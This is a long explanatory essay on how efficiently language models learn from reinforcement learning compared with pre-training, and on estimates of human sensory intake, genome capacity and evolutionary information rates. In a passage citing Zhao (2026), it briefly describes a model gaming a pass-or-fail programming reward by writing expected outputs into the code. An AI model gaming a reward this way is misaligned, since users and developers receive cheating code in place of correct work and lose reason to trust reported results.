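The agents also cost more per game than the human testers. Astra's best result cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if that paid for one pass through the 55 hidden games. The human testers received around $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Tycho's run on the easier public games cost $2,986, or about $120 per game, so the gap between agents and humans may shrink quickly.

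The count also starts at zero for both the model and the person when the game begins. It excludes the model's training, as well as the person's upbringing and evolutionary history. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures the speed of the inner loop. Doubling the model's training would affect its efficiency score only if the model played better as a result.

The kind of task also matters. In these games, an action in a given situation always has the same effect, so one observation can reveal what might take thousands of samples to estimate in a random environment. The player can usually undo a mistake or restart the level, so there are no traps like those that defeat even AIXI. Each game also has a definite goal that a person can reach within about 20 minutes. By contrast, a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the action, and it may have to try the same grip many times to learn how often it fails. ARC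 Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

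## Calculations and training results for language models

Developers use two main stages to train language models like those that played ARC-AGI-3. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of existing text. Reinforcement learning then improves its performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In 2025, several writers calculated that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information relative to the computation used. Yet it was producing large gains at the time, and researchers still disagree about what those gains consist of.

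### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with a set of tests. The model makes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts, which run from the first line of reasoning to the final answer. The program scores each rollout 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful rollouts more likely.

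*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, which subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each rollout. If two of eight rollouts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right rollout gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO also divides these numbers by the spread of rewards in the group. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right rollouts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the results.

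Every token in a rollout gets the same score. If the model writes three pages of unhelpful reasoning and then one decisive line, the update reinforces both equally, and it takes many rollouts to separate the useful text from the rest. Scores are measured relative to the group's average, so when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group has no effect on the update.

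### How much a verdict can teach

Information theory measures in bits how much an observation tells someone who could not have predicted it. The result of a fair coin toss is one bit. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) works out how many bits a model can gain from a demonstration of a right answer, and how many from a verdict on its own attempt. Both depend on the pass rate p, the probability that a rollout is right. A demonstration supplies −log₂(p) bits, which is a lot if the model would hardly ever have found the answer by itself. A verdict supplies at most

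H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity, the binary entropy, averages what a success and a failure would each tell the model, weighted by how often they occur. It is never more than 1.

| Pass rate | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a verdict, at most | Chance that 8 rollouts include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
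| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 99.2% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |

At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a success would provide 16.6 bits, but nearly every verdict is a predictable failure. The model needs about 100,000 rollouts to collect 18 bits, roughly what a single demonstration provides. The shortage is worst at the start of learning. The pass rate must rise tenfold almost five times to get from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, and a verdict carries more than about 0.3 bits only during the last of these rises. Above a pass rate of one half, verdicts carry more information than demonstrations, because the model learns more from its rare failures than from another example of what it usually does.

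The information gained from repeated attempts at one problem grows more slowly than the number of attempts. If the problem has a single right answer, all rollouts that end in the same answer get the same verdict. *sft v rl* proves that a group of K rollouts can supply at most log₂(K + 1) bits about the right answer, which is 3.2 bits for 8 rollouts and 5 bits for 32.

*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) studies the hardest version of this situation, in which a checker accepts or rejects complete answers and all answers are equally likely at first. A learner may need 2^k − 1 checks to be certain of finding a k-bit answer. For 20 bits that is 1,048,575 checks, the same as for the combination lock with 20 presses and no display. Easier, related tasks can shorten the search, because each well-chosen bit they reveal about the answer halves the number of checks. Ten such bits reduce it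 to 1,023. This is the mathematical case for a curriculum, in which a model practises on easy problems before hard ones. Yueksel also points out that an accepted answer is worth more than the one bit in the verdict, because the learner can use the answer as it stands.

### The comparison with pre-training

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to leading models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict most of that information from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of its training. In reinforcement learning, the model must finish a rollout before it receives a reward. Ord estimated that a rollout takes more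 than 10,000 tokens for hard mathematics problems and perhaps a million for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The model therefore gains less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, which is tens of thousands to millions of times less than in pre-training.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by an AI company, used a similar argument to make a prediction. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few numbers. The company tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest addition has about 3 million. The training run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the verdicts contained at most 320,000 bits. (If the model met each problem only once,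 the limit for groups brings this down to about 50,000 bits about the answers.)

In reinforcement learning, the smallest addition learned as well as full training did, but in supervised training on large sets of worked examples, small additions ran out of capacity and fell behind. This supports the claim that the changes reinforcement learning makes to a model can be described with few numbers. It does not directly measure the information from the reward, since a model might also need only a small change for reasons unrelated to the reward.

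DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit per rollout, the verdicts would fit into two-thirds of a megabyte. Khatri and colleagues report that the training took 100,000 GPU-hours, so each GPU-hour yielded at most 53 bits from these verdicts.

Ord cautioned that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model passes half the time. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, although Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Most importantly, bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum hardly matters. Ord expected the shortage of information to make progress narrower, not to weaken results on the tasks that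 developers train for.

### Large gains from very little data

A model may need to be told very little to improve at mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem, which asks how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. This raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2 per cent.

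The untrained model could already nearly solve the sail problem. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 per cent of 128 attempts and 12.8, the recorded answer, in 6.3 per cent, although the exact answer is closer to 12.7. A demonstration of the recorded answer would therefore have supplied only four bits, and nothing about wind or sails could have helped with most of the 500 test problems, so the training must have brought out a way of working that the model already had.

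Training on one problem still took many samples. The model wrote 1,024 rollouts of the problem at every step, so it had written 1.9 million by the time it reached its best score. Some gains came much sooner. With a different problem, from number theory, the score reached 64.0 per cent after 20 steps, or about 20,000 rollouts.

Wang and colleagues found that much of this improvement, with one problem or with many, may come from the model learning to present its answers in the required format rather than getting better at mathematics. When they trained it without verdicts, using only a term that rewards variety in the output, the score still rose to 63.4 per cent. Adding the verdicts on the sail problem brought it to 75.6. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another developer, training on the sail problem raised the score only from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent, and training on the 1,209 problems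 raised it to 43.2. Thinking Machines avoided the Qwen2.5 models for some of its tests because their pre-training included data that improve their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains from very little information if pre-training has already brought the solution within reach. Most of the bits in pre-training are irrelevant to any given task, such as the spelling of a surname or a writer's choice between two synonyms, whereas a verdict concerns the goal itself. Ten relevant bits could be enough to pick the best of a thousand ways of working that a model already has. It would be hopeless to learn everything that pre-training stores from verdicts alone. Ord estimates that GPT-4's weights can hold about 30 trillion bits, which would take at least 30 trillion rollouts to fill.

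On this account, the Atari agents needed so much play because they started with random weights and had to learn to interpret the screen from changes in the score, while a language model starts with most of what it needs. This implies that reinforcement learning should work well where the pre-trained model sometimes succeeds, and hardly at all where it never does. The few bits of information in the reward must also favor the intended behavior. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, notes that a model can game a pass-or-fail reward for programs by writing the expected outputs directly into the code, and the reward then reinforces cheating instead of correct programming.

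### What more computation buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to find out how results improve as this kind of training continues. They measured the share of rollouts that were right on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted the results with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share at the start, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 0.21, A is 0.61, C_mid is 2,000 processor-hours and B is 1. The first 2,000 hours add 20 percentage points, the next 6,000 add 12, and the 24,000 after that add fewer than 6.

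In the study's longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The run took 7,400 steps, which would total 5.7 million rollouts at the study's usual 768 per step, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero used.

Different training methods had different ceilings. One cause was that the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the last layer with greater numerical precision removed most of this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, including the order of the problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. As in the Atari comparisons, methods that looked best after a short run sometimes lost their lead in a long one.

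Model size mattered even more. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a much larger model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. This is what we would expect from the information argument if the larger model started with a higher pass rate on hard problems, since each verdict would then carry more information.

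Each curve describes one model and one set of problems, so its ceiling is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that how well the curves predict later results depends on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable?

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among things a model can already do, a model without that training should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k rollouts is right. For a problem with pass rate p, the expected value is

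pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the untrained model has a pass rate of 50 per cent on one and 2 per cent on the other. After training, the rates are 95 per cent and zero. Pass@1 has risen from 26 to 47.5 per cent. But pass@256 has fallen from 99.7 to 50 per cent, because the untrained model almost always solves the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model never solves it.

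In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their original versions with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On the science and mathematics test Minerva, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. The trained models' reasoning was also of a kind that the original models were likely to produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones.

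The untrained models could have succeeded over many attempts through lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. The untrained model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its attempts contained valid reasoning. The programming results are also evidence against lucky guessing, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

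Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute the conclusion. If one of eight training rollouts is right, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem therefore cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model produces, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. Most updates in standard training are of this kind. In one run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

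An overall fall in pass@256 can hide gains on individual problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's level. They gave failures a reward of −1 instead of zero, so a group of eight failures can still make the model less likely to repeat those attempts.

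But 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 on a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. Some of the newly solvable problems may have been of this kind.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of training on coverage, the share of problems solved within many attempts, depends on the task. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, with about 1.6 million rollouts. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a task on which the untrained model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On programming contests, adding code to the training problems reversed the direction of the change in coverage.

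After training, the average number of different strategies that the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's attempts followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the untrained model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used a faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

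A simple theory in the same paper explains how coverage can rise or fall without the model learning any new strategy. In the theory, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that before training it picks algebra 60 per cent of the time, exhaustive search 30 per cent and a diagram 10 per cent, and that algebra and diagrams work on all the training problems while search works on none. After long training, the model no longer uses search and still picks algebra six times as often as a diagram. If these preferences carry over to a new problem that only a diagram can solve, the chance of picking the right strategy rises from 10 to 14 per cent. On a problem that needs search, it falls from 30 per cent to zero.

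*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that such losses fall mainly on problems that the model rarely solves before training. Training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct one. For example, at a pass rate of 2 per cent, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 85 per cent of the time. If the untrained model never solves a problem, training can do little to worsen its performance on it.

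The distinction between new and existing abilities is less clear for long tasks. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60 per cent of the time, it completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 90 per cent, it succeeds about once in eight, like the partly trained agent at the combination lock. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that would probably have looked impossible in a test of 1,024 attempts.

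Evidence from inside the models somewhat favours the view that training selects among behaviours a model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This fits the calculation of bits per verdict, which rules out fast learning far beyond that limit but allows the limit to rise as training proceeds.

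### Getting more from each rollout

The limit of one bit comes from giving a single verdict at the end, and developers can change that. The easiest change is to choose problems of suitable difficulty. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, a model has to write about 104 rollouts, in groups of eight, to get one group with both right and wrong answers. At 1 in 2 it needs barely more than eight, a calculated thirteenfold reduction. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) treat such choices as a general principle of agent design, asking which information an agent should seek and which it should retain.

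A model may fail to use the information that easier tasks provide. In Yueksel's experiments, a small network trained under the same fixed limits used all the bits from these tasks when the hidden pattern had 5 dimensions, but none when it had 11.

Step-level rewards give each part of a rollout its own score. *sft v rl* shows that marking each of T tokens right or wrong can supply up to T bits. If the silent combination lock marked each of the 20 presses after the attempt, one episode would reveal the whole combination, whereas without the marks it takes half a million on average. In mathematics, though, someone has to judge whether each line of an argument is a good step. A second model can do this, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that running it uses computation that could have gone into more rollouts. The second model can also be wrong, in which case the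 model being trained learns to satisfy its mistaken judgments.

Value estimates spread the final reward back over earlier steps, as they do for the agent in the grid game. A second network predicts the chance of success after each token. If the prediction jumps from 30 to 80 per cent at one line, the update can credit that line and leave the rest of the rollout almost unchanged. In practice, the gains have been modest. PPO learns these estimates, while GRPO uses the group average instead. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including both of these, and found only minor differences. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on the 1,209 problems gave an average of 35.4 per cent over six tests with PPO and 35.9 per cent with GRPO. To predict reliably, after a few lines, whether an argument will succeed, a network would need much of the skill that training is meant to give the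 model.

The largest measured saving comes from distillation on the model's own outputs. The model writes a rollout, and a stronger model, the teacher, scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. The learner gets thousands of corrections per rollout, in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Thinking Machines has since reported learning 50 to 100 times as fast as with feedback on outcomes alone. This figure doesn't include training the teacher, which must already have the skill, so the method is better suited to copying an ability into another model than to discovering it. Yue and colleagues found that ordinary distillation, in which a model imitates text written by a stronger one, expanded the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

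Demonstrations carry more bits than verdicts, but some of those bits can make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues also trained their models to imitate 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Google's Gemma model got worse at every kind of task outside the training subject, while the smaller Qwen model, whose behavior was closer to the teacher's, lost less and improved on some tasks. In their theory, verdicts reinforce every strategy that works, while imitation reinforces only the one the teacher happened to use.

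Written reflection lets a model use feedback that a score leaves out. Zhao observes that a failed test shows only that a program is wrong, while a compiler error can identify the line and the type of mistake. A model can read the error message, write down what went wrong, and keep the note in its context for the next attempt. This is a form of in-context learning, so the note can help immediately, as written advice did for the program-learning model of Colas and colleagues. However, the note helps only while it stays in the context, and a wrong note can mislead the model. To make the lesson permanent, the developer has to train the model on it, for example by adding the corrected attempts to the training data.

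## Estimates of what evolution and childhood supply

Reinforcement learning works on language models largely because they have already done most of their learning in pre-training. The same may be true of people. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes those hours as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pre-training, which built on assumptions supplied by evolution. On this view, people seem efficient mainly because most comparisons leave out their earlier learning.

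Evolution is also evidence for the power of trial and error. Natural selection produced human beings through random mutation and unequal numbers of surviving offspring, without foresight or a teacher. In 2021, TechTalks took this as proof that "Reward is enough" is right in principle, with survival as the reward. It added that engineers repeating the process would have to simulate the world, perhaps down to the quantum scale, from an exact starting state, and that nobody knows the state of the Earth four billion years ago. A run that started eight million years ago would be shorter, but its starting state would have to include millions of species that depend on one another.

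Both arguments could be right, since a very slow process may produce a fast learner. To see how much each explains, we need to estimate how much data a child takes in, how much information a genome can hold, and how many lives it took for that information to evolve.

### The words a person hears

In June 2026, Patel published *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which compares how much language people and language models take in. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day takes in 210 million words by age 18. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold.

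On Patel's figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion. It reaches a million only at 200 trillion, so "a hundred thousand-fold" would be a better summary. His estimate for people may be too high, though. His rate is almost exactly a million words a month, which the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child. For a child who hears half as much, the ratio doubles.

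The ratio does not measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different abilities. A young adult speaks one or two languages and may know one trade, while a frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming. The ratio also reflects how much text developers choose to use. By Frank's figures, GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, or 2,500 times a person's 200 million, and a later commercial model reportedly trained on 3.6 trillion, or 18,000 times. The later model was not necessarily a slower learner, since text has been so plentiful that developers found it cheaper to add more than to learn more from each document. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text.

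Size might explain part of the difference, since larger networks need less data. Patel assumes that the brain has 100 trillion connections and a frontier model about 5 trillion parameters, but he argues that this gap in size can't explain enough of the difference. In the standard formula for language models, the avoidable error has two parts, one that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as the data increase. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget well, the two parts are about equal. An infinitely large network would remove the first part, so the second could double without making the model worse. If the second part shrinks with roughly the 0.3 power of the amount of data, letting it double cuts the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, which is far short of 50,000. The formula describes present-day networks, however, and a different learning method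 might make better use of the brain's size.

Driving is harder to compare. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have used three to four orders of magnitude more data than a teenager gets in a lifetime. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system engaged. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles are only about 70 times those waking hours, although the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. The essay suggests that model size matters more in driving than elsewhere, because the network that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory.

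### What the eyes add

Children learn through their senses long before they can read, and Patel estimates that including all sensory input would raise a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the person receives 10 to 100 billion tokens and the model 10 to 100 trillion, the ratio of the model's total to the person's falls to between 100 and 10,000.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further and argues that a small child has seen more data than any language model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an early version of the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain through a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allows 10 bytes per second for each fibre:

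16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 1,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He compared this with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 × 10^13 bytes, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much, though these inputs give a ratio of 77. In the version in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, and the child has taken in about the same amount. The child's advantage disappears partly because this version's estimate for vision is about ten times lower.

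Other researchers' figures vary even more. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the million fibres from one eye carry at most 100 million bits per second, at 50 pulses per second and 2 bits per pulse. That is 12.5 bytes per second per fibre, close to LeCun's earlier assumption. But *The restless brain* says that only a million bits per second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive.

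It is unclear whether the volume of visual data matters. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, estimates in a comment on the LessWrong essay that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of sensory data. Yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. Patel makes the same argument, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) adds that deaf or blind people often reason normally even when their language suffers.

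This is strong evidence that people don't need a thousand trillion bytes of images to become intelligent. It does not show that words alone would be enough, since a blind child still handles objects, drops them, and learns how other people respond. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage, because a learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts share information.

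Children can also choose what to look at and ask about, whereas a model in pre-training receives whatever text the developer supplies. In theory, this active learning could explain the whole gap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts this, because what children choose to explore does not seem especially informative.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also reviewed decades of measurements of how much information people use in what they do. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded cube-solving, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled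 pack of cards in 12.74 seconds gives almost 18 bits per second. Some activities are faster, including reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, but all are far below the billion or so bits per second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

The table applies the different rates to the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
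|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's earlier estimate | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes | 12 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later estimate | about 14 million | about 100 terabytes | about the same |
| Signals leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7 terabytes | 14 times less |
| Input layer of the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes | 1,400 times less |
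| Behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 | 72 megabytes | 1.4 million times less |

The choice of where to measure changes the answer by a factor of 16 million. The last row also compares unlike quantities, since it sets information that the child has used against raw bytes of text, most of which a reader could predict. A better comparison uses Ord's estimate that a model gains about 3 bits per token in pre-training, or 30 to 300 trillion bits from 10 to 100 trillion tokens. At 10 bits per second, an 18-year-old has taken in 3.8 billion bits while awake, so the model has taken in 8,000 to 80,000 times as much information. This is about a sixth of the ratio for tokens.

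It is not clear that 10 bits per second limits learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. A person might therefore absorb much that typing and memory tests would not reveal. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) notes that the claim that brains are slow is still disputed.

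Zheng and Meister use an old experiment on kittens to answer the objection that people learn unconsciously from everything they see. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. They saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this fact perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other overall statistics, such as the mixture of colours in natural scenes, also take few bits to learn. But a child also learns to recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of kinds of object, which no such simple statistic describes. The calculation shows that one much-cited case of unconscious learning involves little information, but it doesn't show that all cases do.

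### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take four forms, so it holds 2 bits, and the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size if each base pair takes a full byte.) Only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, and much of the rest has nothing to do with the brain.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the size of a complete list of the brain's wiring. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least a thousand connections. Identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. A list of all 10^14 connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), Zador's laboratory estimated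 that a list for the cortex alone would exceed the genome's capacity by five to six orders of magnitude.

Some animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, do not have this problem. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list of the connections would take only about 7 kilobytes, and its wiring is much the same in every individual of an inbred strain. In larger brains, the genome has to specify rules for growing the wiring instead. A single rule that joins each neuron to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size. The human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about a hundred types, as Zheng and Meister point out, and one change to a gene can alter the connections of a type everywhere in the eye. Convolutional networks are designed in a similar way, with the same filters applied across the whole image.

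Zador argues that this small inheritance explains most of what animals do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. When foster mothers of another species raise young deer mice, the mice still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. No learning algorithm could have found these behaviours in so short a life. Innate structure also prepares animals to learn. A rat pup forms a map of space the first time it explores outside the nest. Its brain already has the machinery for mapping, but the pup has to learn each place.

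Zador suggests that the small size of the genome may even be an advantage. A genome too small to store specific solutions has to encode general rules, which are more likely to work in new circumstances. The wiring of the visual cortex, for example, closely resembles that of the auditory cortex. As evidence that evolution could have given people a larger genome, he mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence at best, because a larger genome does not necessarily contain more useful instructions.

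Patel starts from the same bottleneck but concludes that people must learn nearly all of their equivalent of a frontier model's parameters within their lifetime. Those parameters take up terabytes, so the genome cannot contain anything like a pre-trained model. This makes human learning look more impressive. The LessWrong essay agrees that "evolution" explains little by itself. Whatever closes the gap has to fit into the genome and do a specific job, and researchers still have to identify that job.

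The bottleneck limits how long the instructions can be, but short instructions can have large effects. In experiments by Thinking Machines, 3 million added parameters could store everything a much larger model learned from reinforcement learning. The genome could in principle store about 390 million parameters of 16 bits each. If Zheng and Meister are right about the pace of learning, a person acquires 3.8 billion bits by age 18, which is less than the genome could hold. Even a century of learning around the clock at 10 bits per second would total less than 4 gigabytes, whereas they estimate that the brain's connections could store 50 terabytes. On their figures, most of the brain's storage is spare or redundant, so Patel's premise that childhood has to supply terabytes of parameters is wrong.

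An experiment with language models shows that a learner can acquire useful general assumptions from little data. According to the LessWrong essay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 160 million tokens of simple grids, which changed according to a different hidden rule in each sequence, and then on ordinary text. The network learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Training first on the grids also helped more than training first on ten times as much ordinary text. This supports Zador's idea that general structure can carry over between very different tasks, but a 1.6-fold speedup is tiny next to a gap of tens of thousands of times.

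### How quickly selection can fill it

In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura connected the rate at which natural selection stores information in a species' genome to the number of deaths that selection causes. Suppose one individual in a million carries a better version of a gene. In every generation, half the population dies without offspring, non-carriers first, and the survivors have two offspring each. The share of carriers then doubles each generation until everyone carries the better version, which takes about 20 generations. Picking one option out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the species gains about one bit per generation. If only a tenth of the population dies because of its genes, the rate falls to −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits per generation.

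Robert Worden later applied a limit of this kind to separate parts of the body. The information that shapes the brain can grow only as fast as selection on differences between brains allows, so deaths caused by weak immune systems, for example, add nothing to it.

Sexual reproduction changes the calculation considerably. Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 paper cites upper limits that the physicist David MacKay calculated for species with and without sexual reproduction, assuming that the effects of different genes add up. The reason for the difference is visible in a simple model. Suppose a genome consists of a million switches, each with one better setting, and every individual starts with random settings. Individuals have 500,000 correct settings on average, with a standard deviation of 500. If the half of the population with fewer correct settings dies, the survivors average about 400 more correct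 settings than the population did before selection.

Without sex, each offspring is a copy of its parent apart from new mutations. In a population of a million, repeated halving leaves only one individual's descendants after about 20 generations, so the original variety is lost. Two good mutations in different families can never combine, so one has to arise after the other in the same line. Progress slows to roughly one correct setting per generation, and the species needs around half a million generations to get the rest right.

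Sex reshuffles the parents' switches in every generation, which restores the variety. Selection can then favour the better setting of every switch at once, because each death removes many bad settings. The gain stays near 400 per generation at first, and the species needs only about 2,000 generations. In general, the initial rate is about 0.4 times the square root of the number of switches.

Both versions of the model give optimistic rates, because in nature many deaths are due to chance, genes affect one another, and selection has to keep removing harmful mutations to preserve what it has already stored. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. As a rough total, at the slower rate of one bit per generation and with one generation per year, selection could have stored at most a billion bits in that time, or 125 megabytes. At the faster rate, the size of the genome would be the tighter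 limit.

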